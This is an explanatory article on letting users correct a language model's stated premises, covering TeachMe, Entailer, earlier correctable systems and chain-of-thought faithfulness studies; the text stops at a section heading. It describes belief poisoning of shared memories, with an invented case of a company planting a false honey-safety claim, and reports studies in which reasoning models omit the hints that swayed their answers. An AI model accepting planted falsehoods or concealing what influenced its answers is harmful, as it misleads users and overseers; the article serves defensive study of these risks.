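# Letting Users Correct a Deployed Model's Stated Premises While Guarding Against Belief Poisoning

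## What user correction involves and how it can go wrong

User correction means letting users of a question-answering system mark something it relied on as wrong, and saving what they said to improve later answers. The system is now usually a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that answers by continuing the text it receives. An ordinary chatbot gives an answer and perhaps some explanation, while a correctable system also lists the reasons behind the answer and lets the user correct any of them.

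Suppose a parent asks such a system whether a ten-month-old can eat honey. The system answers yes and gives two reasons, that honey is a natural food and that natural foods are safe for babies. The parent marks the second reason false and types that honey can carry spores that cause botulism in children under one. The system stores that sentence. When the parent asks a week later about biscuits made with raw honey, the system retrieves the stored sentence and answers no.

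Suppose someone at a company that sells honey-based baby food asks the same system the original question. The system answers no, because honey can carry the spores. The person presses the same button, marks that reason false, and types that pasteurised honey is safe from birth. This is false, because pasteurisation does not reliably kill the spores. But the sentence is on topic and sounds at least as well informed as the parent's, and the system stores it in the same way.

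Both exchanges are invented, but they illustrate most of the difficulty. In each, a stranger disagrees with the system in a short sentence, and the system was built to accept such corrections.

### The terms, and how a stored sentence changes an answer

A *belief* of a model is a statement the model answers "yes" to when asked whether it is true. This definition comes from *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems* (Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark, 2022), which introduced TeachMe, a question-answering system that users can correct. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model has inner experience, and its main advantage is that anyone can run the test. A *stated premise* is a belief that the system shows the user as a reason for its answer. A *correction* is a user's statement that a stated premise is false, or that a fact the answer needs is missing. A correction that is wrong is a *false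 correction*, whatever the user's motive.

A language model stores what it learns in training in its *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a text. A *frozen model* is one whose weights no longer change. A system that uses a frozen model can still learn if it keeps a *correction memory*, a store of users' statements outside the model. To *write* is to add an entry to this memory, and to *read* is to fetch an entry and place it in the model's input when a later question comes in.

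Stored sentences can change a model's answer because its output depends on both its weights, θ, and the text it is given. Without a memory, the model assigns each possible answer a probability given the question, P(answer | question; θ). With a memory, a search step finds stored sentences that resemble the question and places them above it, so the model computes P(answer | stored sentences, question; θ). The weights stay the same and only the text changes. For example, a warning about botulism spores placed above the question makes "no" a more likely answer. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues write that supplying retrieved facts as context in TeachMe "encourages (but does not force)" the model to use them.

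A frozen model's weights still hold the old belief after a correction, so the old answer can come back if the search step misses the stored sentence or someone deletes it. This can undo a correct correction, though it also helps when a false one needs to be reversed. The yes-or-no test for belief can give different results with and without the memory attached, so anyone claiming that a system "now believes" something should say whether the test included the memory.

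### Three places a correction can end up

A designer can send a correction to one user's memory, to a memory that many users share, or into the model's weights.

A false correction stored in one user's memory mainly harms that user, but the harm can last a long time. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bad entry can return in any number of later sessions. The claim can also become more certain when it is stored, because systems often save a summary instead of the user's exact words. For example, "I think pasteurised honey might be fine" can become "pasteurised honey is fine". The survey describes an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the system in a new one. The stored notes sometimes stated the claim more confidently than the user had, and the systems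 relied on the claim less when the researchers edited the notes.

Deleting the entry may not be enough either, if the system has built other entries on it. Lin and colleagues cite work by Shang and colleagues on agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) that extract reusable skills from past sessions. Removing only the original harmful skills recovered little of the lost performance, while also removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all. Those entries were procedures, not factual premises, so the result may not carry over in full, but a meal plan drawn up on the assumption that honey is safe could plausibly still cause harm after that assumption is deleted.

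An error in a shared memory reaches everyone whose question retrieves it. Moving a correction from one user's memory into a store that serves others is called *promotion*, and it tends to strip away context. The people who later receive the sentence about pasteurised honey do not see who typed it or why. According to the survey, when a system condenses a bad entry into a general lesson, the lesson may also be retrieved ahead of other entries and appear more authoritative. Good corrections spread the same way. If a thousand parents ask about honey, one true entry in a shared store can correct a thousand answers, where a private one would have helped a single family. There is no obvious way to spread the parent's correction this widely without also spreading the company's, unless the system can tell the two apart.

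Corrections are hardest to undo when they are stored in the model's weights. Developers can put them there by retraining the model on users' feedback or by model editing, which alters particular weights to change a particular answer. Either way, the correction is no longer a sentence that someone can look up, date and delete. It affects every user of the new version and may also change answers on unrelated subjects. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues left their model frozen partly because editing methods, as of 2022, had worked only in limited settings, such as fixing a single error, and even then could cause uncontrollable changes elsewhere.

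### Four kinds of bad entry

A store of user corrections can go wrong even when nobody is trying to sabotage it, though people who write about this problem tend to focus on sabotage. A defence against one sort of bad entry may not work against another.

Honest mistakes are the simplest case. A grandparent who has always believed that pasteurised honey is harmless may type the same sentence the company typed. Other users overgeneralise from a correct observation. A parent who writes "honey is dangerous for children" corrects the model's answer about the ten-month-old but makes its answer about a six-year-old with a cough wrong. Checking claims against a reliable source should catch many of these mistakes, and most of the users who made them would be glad of the check.

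Some statements are true only for the person who made them. "Peanuts are unsafe" is correct and important in a household with an allergic child, but wrong as a general rule about feeding children. A fact-check is the wrong tool for such a statement because it would either reject something this family needs or, if the system defers to the user, apply it to families it does not fit. The statement is a good entry if it is kept in the right memory and labeled with a *scope*, meaning the users, tasks and period for which the correction should hold.

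Disputed opinions are a different case. A user might delete the premise that letting a baby cry itself to sleep does no harm. Parents disagree about this, partly because they differ on how to weigh a baby's distress against a parent's exhaustion, which no reference work will settle. The system can record that this user rejects the premise and answer them accordingly. But if it writes the user's view into a shared store as a fact, the last user to correct the premise decides the matter for everyone.

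The remaining case is *belief poisoning*, which means deliberately planting a false statement so that the system later relies on it. Unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, a person planting a falsehood adapts. They can choose wording that passes the checks (as with "pasteurised" above), enter the falsehood again from other accounts, and wait. The motive isn't always money. In 2016, users goaded Microsoft's chatbot Tay into abusive posts within a day of its launch.

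The grandparent and the company typed the same sentence, so a filter that checks only an entry's wording cannot tell which kind it is. To tell them apart, a system needs *provenance*, a record of who or what supplied the entry, when, and in what context. *Cross-user contamination* is harm to one user from information another supplied. It does not require bad intent, so any of the four kinds can cause it once an entry leaves its author's memory.

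### Earlier systems that users could correct

The idea predates language models by decades. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1977) presented Teiresias, a program that helped a human expert add knowledge to another program in restricted English. Davis's longer 1979 article of the same title walks through a complete session of repairing MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics by chaining together several hundred if-then rules supplied by specialists.

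In the session, MYCIN has named two organisms as likely causes of a patient's infection. The expert replies that one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, should not be there and that two others are missing. Teiresias displays the rule that led to *Pseudomonas*. The expert accepts the rule but objects that it should not have applied to this patient, because it requires the organism's category to be unknown and MYCIN should have been able to work out the category. Teiresias then displays the two rules that might have done so and shows which clause blocked each. The expert finds nothing wrong with those either, so a rule must be missing, and the expert types one in. Teiresias mistranslates it at first, and the expert corrects the translation clause by clause. Before saving the rule, the program points out that most rules on this topic also mention where the organism entered the body, and offers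 to add such a clause. It then records the author, the date, the patient and the expert's reason for the change, and reruns the case, which no longer produces any of the three errors.

This is already most of a modern correction system, including provenance. The demonstration was favourable, though, because Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule from a working program, so the answer was bound to be one missing rule. He says that repairing one rule at a time suits the later stages of construction, when little is missing. He also left the problem of how a new rule affects all the others largely unsolved. Teiresias let the expert make the final decision, and its tests checked only whether the new rule was well formed, resembled its neighbours and fixed the case at hand. A false rule could pass all of these tests, though this hardly mattered when a few physicians were working on a research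 program.

Kim and Pearl (1987), in *Convince*, built a decision aid that questioned a user in stylised English about a situation and turned the replies into a network, with variables as nodes and causal relationships as links. As evidence came in, the program updated the probabilities across the network by Bayesian inference. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues group Convince with Teiresias as early attempts to have users debug rule-based representations, and judge that such attempts "had limited success". The term rule-based fits Teiresias better than Convince. Convince contributed a structure that came from the user's own account of the situation and carried degrees of belief rather than yes-or-no values.

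Hixon, Clark and Hajishirzi (2015), in *Learning Knowledge Graphs for Question Answering through Conversational Dialog*, built KnowBot, which discussed school science questions with users in free text, so they no longer had to think in rules. One question asked whether a wax crayon, a plastic spoon, a rubber eraser or an iron nail conducts electricity best. KnowBot's collection included a sentence saying that metals conduct electricity, but the program had no link between iron and metal. When the user explained that iron conducts "because its metal", KnowBot extracted the link and chose the nail.

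The arithmetic behind this is simple. For each candidate answer, KnowBot turned the question and answer into a statement Q and compared it with science sentences S from its collection, using the score

$$\alpha(Q,S) = \frac{\text{number of known relations between concepts in } Q \text{ and concepts in } S}{\text{number of distinct concepts in } Q \text{ and } S \text{ together}}$$

If the two sentences contain eight distinct concepts and KnowBot has two relations between them, the score is 0.25. One more relation from the user raises it to 0.375, which may be enough to beat another answer's score. The conversation ended successfully once the user's preferred answer had the highest score.

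KnowBot correctly answered 44 of 107 questions from a New York exam for nine- and ten-year-olds without help. For another 10, its collection held no sentence supporting the right answer, so users worked on the remaining 53. KnowBot adopted the user's answer in 55.6% of 27 conversations when it asked open questions, and in 49.1% of 57 when it also proposed pairs of concepts to relate. A baseline that only added the user's keywords to its search did so in 5.7% of 35. The samples are small and users chose which version to talk to, but that choice alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap over the baseline. A more serious limitation is that the users were colleagues and interns at the Allen Institute for AI, all of them trying to help. The stopping rule tracked the user's answer, not the correct one, so a user set on a wrong answer could in principle have argued KnowBot into it.

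KnowBot also pooled what it learned from all its conversations into one graph, making it an early example of a shared correction memory. To reduce noise, it ignored any relation that appeared in only one user utterance, and Hixon and colleagues found that even this crude filter improved performance. Requiring repetition is a decent safeguard against slips of the tongue, but it protects much less against popular misconceptions. It protects even less against a user who deliberately repeats a false claim, because the filter counted utterances rather than users and the sessions were anonymous.

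### Assistants that remember

For most of this history, a small number of well-disposed people corrected research prototypes. Now the most widely used assistants carry memories from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a new memory system for ChatGPT, which has to work for "hundreds of millions of users" over several years. The rollout began on 4 June 2026, the day *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026) was published. When ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it mostly saved things on a strong cue, such as a request to remember a trip. The new system runs in the background, draws on many past conversations, and revises its own entries as time passes, so a trip planned for July becomes a trip taken in July. A summary page shows users the highlights and lets them correct or dismiss particular details.

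Other companies have made similar changes. In August 2026, Anthropic extended Claude's memory to work across chats and Cowork sessions and gave users more control over what it saves (Bonifacic, 2026, *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*). In November, Google began rolling out a page where Gemini users can see, edit and delete what the assistant remembers about them (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*). The page is officially for adults in the United States on a paid plan, but *Android Authority*, which ran the report, also found it working on a free account outside the country.

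The habit of correcting an assistant's memory is spreading quickly, but these pages mostly show users information about themselves, such as a diet, a home town or a camera. The user is nearly always the best authority on such matters, so a system that simply accepts the correction will seldom go wrong. The premise about honey, however, is a claim about the world, and the parent, the grandparent and the baby-food company have no special authority on it. A memory summary also does not show which claims of that sort a given answer relied on.

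## Getting the model to state the premises behind its answer

Users can correct only what a system shows them, so a correctable system has to state its premises. If a parent sees only the answer "yes, a ten-month-old can eat honey," they can reject it but cannot correct the belief behind it, that natural foods are safe for babies. That belief may later produce another bad answer, such as one about raw milk.

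Showing a premise helps only if the answer depends on it. Suppose the model answers "yes" because its training text contained many recipes for honeyed porridge, and adds the sentence about natural foods because people often justify food choices that way. The parent marks the sentence false, the system stores the correction, and the answer is still "yes". To the parent, it looks as if the system forgot the correction, but the sentence never influenced the answer.

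### Choosing the answer by its premises

Entailer (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022), the question-answering part of TeachMe, deals with this by choosing its answer according to how well the premises support it. It uses one language model with 11 billion weights, trained to write premises for a statement, score whether a statement is true, and score whether a set of premises establishes a statement. An ordinary program calls the model for each task in turn.

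Suppose the question is whether a suit of armor or a wooden spoon conducts electricity. (The armor is the researchers' example; the spoon and the scores below are invented.) Entailer first turns each option into a *hypothesis*, a plain sentence such as "A suit of armor conducts electricity." The model then writes premises that would *entail* the hypothesis, meaning that a person who accepted the premises would normally accept the hypothesis too. For the armor, it writes "A suit of armor is made of metal" and "Metals conduct electricity."

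It also writes premises for the spoon, perhaps including "Wood conducts electricity", because the model will produce support for almost anything. An early version explained that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. So Entailer next puts each premise back to the model as a separate question, asking whether it is true, and also asks whether the premises really entail the hypothesis. Each reply yields a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as belief. The score of the whole proof is the product:

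$$s_{\text{proof}}(H) = s(p_1) \times s(p_2) \times \dots \times s_e(P \vdash H)$$

The *p*'s are the premises, and the last factor is the score for the step from the premises *P* to the hypothesis *H*. If the armor's premises score 0.97 and 0.98 and the step scores 0.95, the proof scores 0.90. The spoon's proof fails because the model gives a low score to the premise that wood conducts electricity.

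Entailer can also try to prove a premise in the same way, and keeps the extra layer only if it scores higher than the model's direct judgment of that premise. In its best configuration, it built proofs up to three layers deep and sampled six candidate proofs for the top step. Entailer then chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof.

Correcting a premise matters because Entailer multiplies the scores in a proof. If new information lowers the score of "Metals conduct electricity" from 0.98 to 0.05, the proof's score falls from 0.90 to about 0.05. Entailer must then find a proof of the same answer that doesn't use that premise, or choose another answer. It may well find such a proof, so even a successful correction does not guarantee a new answer.

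Tafjord and colleagues call an explanation *truthful* if the model believes the premises, and *faithful* if the answer follows from them. A truthful and faithful explanation can still contain a false premise, such as "Natural foods are safe for babies", and support a wrong answer. Such an explanation is especially useful to a user who wants to correct the system, because it exposes a false belief that the answer rests on. An explanation is untruthful if the model would deny one of the premises when asked about it separately. It is unfaithful if the model believes the premises but the answer doesn't follow from them, as with "honey is sweet".

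Faithfulness is easy to lose. When the system chose between the best proof and the model's direct guess by taking whichever had the higher confidence, its answer differed from the best-proved one for 16.8% of questions in OpenBookQA, which covers school science, and 14.2% in QuaRTz, which covers how one quantity affects another.

Entailer was about as accurate when it answered by proof as the same model was when it answered directly. With proofs it scored 75.2% on OpenBookQA and 75.4% on QuaRTz, compared with 75.2% and 74.1% for direct answers. Answering by proof was slower, taking about 360 seconds for a four-option question with proofs up to three layers deep.

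Six annotators also compared Entailer's one-layer proofs with explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering system, on 100 questions. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations, and preferred Entailer's by 57% to 23%. They rated about 90% of Entailer's premises correct. The annotators worked at the researchers' own institute, though they did not know two systems were involved. A bigger limitation is that the comparison covered only explanations of correct answers, whereas a user who wants to correct something is usually looking at the explanation of a wrong one.

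The researchers examined 51 wrong answers, all to OpenBookQA questions that the model got right when answering directly. False beliefs caused 33% of the errors, such as the belief that plants grow closer together as water becomes scarce. Another 20% came from flawed questions, and the remaining 47% from bad reasoning, where the premises could be true and the answer still wrong. For example, Entailer inferred that seeds are often inside a strawberry because seeds are often inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit. A user has no false premise to mark there, which is why TeachMe also lets users block an inference. The sample probably overstates the share of bad reasoning, because a model with a false belief will often get the direct answer wrong too, and the researchers excluded those cases.

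### Reading premises from a chain of thought

Few systems now work like Entailer. A *reasoning model* writes a *chain of thought*, a stretch of working text, before its final answer, and the easiest way to get premises is to take them from that text. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2022, that a prompted chain of thought could supply the premises if further queries confirmed that the model believed each premise and the inference. Taking premises from the chain of thought lets a designer use a much stronger model than Entailer's, but without the scoring rule, nothing forces the final answer to follow from that text.

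Users often don't see the reasoning text itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary of the reasoning. Before a user reads a premise there, important parts of it could have been changed or dropped, either when the model wrote out its reasoning or when that reasoning was summarised.

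Researchers who study chains of thought use "faithful" more strictly than Entailer's designers did, to mean that the text reports what influenced the answer. Their standard experiment adds a known influence to the question and checks whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints toward a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, another claimed that the model had picked it in an earlier conversation, and a third presented it as information from a stolen answer key. Young kept only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, 10,276 across the five text-based hints, and had another model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

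Models mentioned the hint in 69.7% of cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. They mentioned the hint about an earlier conversation least often, in 35.5% of cases. This hint most resembles an entry retrieved from memory, so a system that relies on its memory may leave such entries out of its stated premises. A careful designer would list the retrieved entries separately instead of trusting the model to mention them.

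The exact rates deserve little weight. Judging the same cases a second way, by keyword matching backed by a panel of three models, gave an overall rate of 82.6% and raised the rate for the professor hint from 53.9% to 97.3%. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8%, while Chen and colleagues found 39% in 2025 (and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a looser standard of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Newer frontier models also seem to be misled by such hints less often. But even the more lenient method found no acknowledgment in about one in six cases.

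The gap between the reasoning and the final answer was much larger. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the hints in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers a user would read. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, but the user doesn't see the premise in either case.

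A chain of thought can also contain premises that make no difference. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by stopping a model after each step of its reasoning and letting it finish 50 times from there. The share of those runs that reach the model's original answer is the value of that point in the text, and the *advantage* of a step is the value after it minus the value before it:

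$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where *s* is the text so far, *a* the next step, *V* the value before the step and *Q* the value after it. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it shifted the value by more than 0.1. In one geometry problem, a step that began by wondering about "an error in the problem setup" changed nothing, while a similar-looking one about the coordinates of a point raised the value from about 52% to 94%.

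The researchers then gave a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 stories in which most readers thought the author had behaved badly, and asked for its verdict. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When a hint said the author had done nothing wrong, the model agreed with it 95% of the time, and only 15% of responses contained one. Even steps that mentioned the hint usually added nothing, because the hint had settled the answer before the reasoning began. However, Du and colleagues point out that a logically required step can still have zero advantage if the model was certain to write it anyway.

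Off-the-shelf models did poorly at reading the text and picking out the premises that matter. On math problems, where about 2% of the small model's steps were consequential, the best off-the-shelf judge scored roughly one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise would allow. Training a judge for the task helped a good deal when the final answer was wrong, which is when users most need it.

A premise's position in the text may be a better guide. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that models typically settle on an answer abruptly, often in a single step and well before the reasoning ends. The steps after that point left the probability of the answer unchanged, and stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. A premise that first appears after this point is a poor candidate for correction.

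Some chains also fail Entailer's belief test, because the model rejects a step it wrote when asked about it separately. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) collected answers in which a model had taken a plainly illogical shortcut. It reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its non-thinking mode, reviewed its own work in a separate chat, it flagged a clearly illogical step in all 13 cases that humans had confirmed. Checking each premise in a fresh query would catch such cases, but of the 69 questions in total, the model also flagged 40 that had no confirmed error.

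### Checking a premise by changing it

A designer can test whether an answer depends on a premise by changing the premise and running the model again. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a careful version of this test, which splits the reasoning into steps, alters one, deletes everything after it, and makes the model continue from the altered text. Deleting the later steps matters because they may repeat the original claim. Having the model continue matters because a model that receives the altered reasoning in a new turn can work out the answer again from the question.

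In the honey example, the model answers "yes" and states that honey is a natural food and that natural foods are safe for babies. The designer reruns it 20 times from the unaltered premises, and it answers "yes" 19 times. Then the designer changes the second premise to "Some natural foods are unsafe for babies", deletes what follows, and gets "yes" in 5 runs out of 20. The effect of the premise is the difference between the two rates:

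$$\text{effect}(p) = P(\text{yes} \mid p) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{not } p) = 0.95 - 0.25 = 0.70$$

The designer restores that premise and changes the other one to "Honey is not a natural food". The model still answers "yes" in 18 of 20 runs, an effect of 0.05. Rewording the second premise without changing its meaning leaves the count at 19 of 20, so the large drop did not come just from changing the wording. These counts are invented, but if real results looked like them, the system should invite the parent to correct the claim about natural foods and probably shouldn't display the other premise as a reason.

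*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* names the three ways a run can end: error propagation, where the model carries the change through to a new answer; self-correction, where it rejects the altered step and returns to the old answer; and silent bypass, where it returns to the old answer without comment. These names fit the paper's experiments because the altered step was false. When a user's correction is true, the designer wants error propagation, and self-correction means the model has rejected a true premise. The test measures only how much a premise affects the answer, so a false correction to an influential premise would affect the answer as much as a true one.

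If editing a stated premise changes a model's answer, that does not prove the premise produced the original answer. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) tested this in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* using chains of two to six made-up facts, so that each altered step implied one particular new answer. When they edited the text of a step, Qwen3-4B switched to that answer in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes the words) with those from a run containing the altered step, it switched in 76.9% of cases. The gap was widest on the easiest problems, at about 20 percentage points. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the original answer depended on the step.

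The method may account for part of that gap, because replacing the activations for the underlying fact in the question switched the answer in only 83% of cases. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B is more concerning because its rate under the internal test fell from 68.4% on two-fact chains to 29.7% on six-fact chains, while the results from text edits still looked better.

The text edit is arguably the more relevant test for a correction system, because a user's correction also reaches the model as text. It shows whether correcting the premise would change this answer. The internal test gives better evidence of whether the premise caused the mistake, and so whether the mistake is likely to recur when the system fails to retrieve the correction.

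If the answer stays the same after a premise is changed, the result is also ambiguous. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes failed attempts to identify the role of single steps by deleting or altering them one at a time. They apparently failed because reasoning chains are repetitive and a model can recover the answer from other steps. Changing several related premises together would help, as would a cruder test from *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which replaces the whole chain with an ellipsis. If the answer still doesn't change, the model can reach it without any of the stated premises, and correcting one of them is unlikely to have much effect.

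### Whether users can find the faulty premise

Even if the system shows the premises that matter, a user still has to notice which one is wrong. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people, recruited in university classes, look for a single planted error in reasoning that usually had about four steps. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of errors and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct traces. When the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, they located 57.1% of errors and raised false alarms on 19.2% of correct traces. More participants nevertheless preferred the planned format (26%) than the plain one (22%).

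A plain list of premises therefore looks like a better default than a more elaborate layout, but 95.5% is surely too high to expect in everyday use. Lim and colleagues asked people to look for errors. They also showed each person the same problem in six formats, some with the error and some without, so people could find the error by noticing a number that differed between versions.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to ordinary reading. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short moral scenario, a model's verdict and its reasoning, and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They flagged 69.0% of the reasoning chains that contradicted themselves and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those that left out a needed premise. They also flagged 15.5% of the faultless chains, so the real success rate with omissions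 is even lower. Omissions were also the most common fault in untampered reasoning from six models. An interface that offers only a "this is false" button next to each premise will miss them, because a missing premise has no button. TeachMe's option to report a missing fact helps, but only if the user notices the gap.

People also reported errors more often when the reasoning was worded tentatively (50.4% of chains, flawed and flawless combined) than when it was worded confidently (40.5%), although tone hardly changed their stated trust in the system. Those who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people who had read flawless reasoning.

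The evidence on whether explanations create unwarranted trust is less clear than some of the literature suggests. Palod and colleagues gave hard entrance-exam problems in math, physics and chemistry to five groups of 25 high-school graduates, who mostly could not solve them. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
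|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. Their own results don't fully support this, because people who saw the full reasoning accepted more correct answers and no more wrong ones. The conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, and the two-sided version seems best at exposing wrong answers. But each figure rests on about 100 judgments, so differences of four or seven points could easily be chance. A result that is harder to dismiss is that participants rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. Users'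 sense that they have seen the real reasons is therefore apparently weak evidence that they have.

How much an explanation helps seems to depend heavily on the kind of task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Seeing an explanation afterwards left it at 48.8% but made them more confident. On verbal logic questions from the law school admission test, with 20 people per group, those who saw an explanation written by a language model got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation found the correct answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the other group.

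A likely reason is that readers can check an argument about a logic question using only the text in front of them, but need outside knowledge to check a premise about botulism. Showing premises may therefore help most with inferences, and with facts the user is more likely than the model to get right.

Users' corrections will also be a skewed sample. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people who agreed with a verdict were less likely to report an error in the reasoning behind it. Agreement may have made them less careful, but spotting an error could equally have led people to reject the verdict. If agreement does make people less careful, a correction memory will collect many objections to answers users disliked and few to wrong answers they liked.

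## Recording a correction and applying it to later questions

Once a user has found a faulty premise, the system has to save the correction and use it when a later question calls for it. Saving the correction is easy, and most failures happen later, when the system doesn't find it or retrieves it for an unrelated question. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues reported enough detail about TeachMe to show how often each of these failures happened.

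### How TeachMe stores and reuses a correction

TeachMe shows the user an answer and the premises of the proof that Entailer built for it. A user who disagrees can mark a premise as false or irrelevant, add a missing fact, or accept the facts but reject the reasoning, in which case TeachMe blocks that inference. If TeachMe finds no proof, it lists the facts it considered, including the ones it rejected as false. The user can then pick a fact to use, mark a rejected one as true, or type a new one. After each reply, TeachMe tries the question again.

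In the main example for TeachMe, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers yes, reasoning that a magnet can attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. With this correction, TeachMe still answers yes, but its reason is now that a magnet can attract copper. The first proof did not use this false belief, so the user could not have corrected it earlier. When the user marks it false, TeachMe stores the opposite, "A magnet cannot attract copper", and answers no.

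Later, the user asks whether a magnet can attract a copper pan. TeachMe retrieves the stored sentence about copper, adds its own premise that a copper pan is made of copper, and answers no. The sentence about copper is general enough to apply to the pan, unlike the sentence about the penny, so a user who wants to fix more than one answer should correct the general belief where they can.

The example also contains a false correction, apparently by accident. TeachMe stored "A penny is made of copper" without flagging it, but American pennies have been copper-plated zinc since 1982 and British ones copper-plated steel since 1992, so a magnet will pick up a recent British penny.

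The memory is a plain list of English sentences. To search it, TeachMe uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks sentences by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. For short sentences, the score is roughly

$$\text{score}(q,s) \approx \sum_{w \in q \cap s} \ln\frac{N}{n_w}$$

where *q* is the question, *s* a stored sentence, *N* the number of stored sentences and *n<sub>w</sub>* the number that contain the word *w*. If 10 of 1,000 stored sentences contain "copper", that word adds 4.6 to the score, while a word found in half of them adds only 0.7. The formula knows nothing about meaning, so it can't connect "skunk" with "mammal".

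TeachMe places up to five of the best matches above the question. For each answer option, it makes the model write a separate proof that begins with each retrieved sentence, plus one that can begin with anything. With five retrieved sentences and four options, that makes 24 proofs. The highest-scoring proof determines the answer.

This procedure guarantees that the model considers a correction, but not that the correction changes the answer. On a test question about what plants need to benefit from rain, TeachMe retrieved the true sentence that xylem carries water from a plant's roots to its leaves, and used it to build a valid proof of the right answer. TeachMe didn't choose that proof because the frozen model gave the sentence a belief score of only 0.045. Low belief scores would sometimes block false corrections too, but only those the model already scores low.

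### What the corrections gained and what they broke

For their larger experiment, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues replaced the user with a program. TeachMe answered 4,957 training questions from OpenBookQA, and each time it was wrong, the program stored the key fact from an explanation that crowd workers had written for the dataset. The researchers then tested TeachMe on 500 new questions, with no further teaching. Its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0%. On QuaRTz, with 1,348 training questions and 557 test questions, it rose from 73.6% to 75.9%.

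These gains are modest, as the full system beat the model's direct answers by only 1.8 percentage points on both datasets. Storing the key facts for every training question, including those TeachMe had got right, would have added only about one more point. The conditions were also favourable, because many training and test questions relied on the same facts (the researchers reshuffled QuaRTz to ensure this) and the simulated user always supplied a suitable fact.

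The overall gain also hides many new errors. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by 4.4 points, or 22 questions, but the reported number of answers that changed from wrong to right is 74. About 52 answers must therefore have changed from right to wrong, even though the memory held only facts that the dataset's writers considered correct.

Some of the improvements were also lucky. The researchers examined 50 of the 74 and found that 56% used either the exact fact the question called for or another clearly relevant one. In 20%, the fact was only remotely related, and in 24% it was irrelevant and the proof made no sense. One such proof correctly concluded that dunes are made of the same thing as castles, partly from the premises that some birds and some rabbits live in forests.

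The researchers also ran a small trial with eight colleagues. They chose 31 questions that depended on five facts and that TeachMe mostly got wrong. Each user corrected TeachMe on five of the questions, which took 19 minutes on average, and the researchers tested it on the other 26. Accuracy on those hidden questions rose from 38% to 55%. Across the eight users, 41 answers became right and 7 became wrong.

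In this trial, 12% of user actions marked a premise false, 37% supplied a new fact for TeachMe to use, and 24% reported a missing fact. An interface with only a "false" button would have missed most of this feedback.

The trial looks much safer than the simulation, with about six answers repaired for each one spoiled, compared with fewer than one and a half. Most of that difference comes from where each test started:

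| | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user, 500 answers | 74 of 137 (54%) | about 52 of 363 (14%) |
| Eight users, 208 answers | 41 of about 128 (32%) | 7 of about 80 (9%) |

Most answers in the trial were wrong to begin with, so there were many to fix and few that could be made worse. A current model would get nearly all of these school science questions right, so the opposite would be true. A stray sentence would presumably also be less likely to mislead it, but a designer should not expect the trial's six-to-one ratio to hold for a strong model.

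### Why retrieval was the weak point

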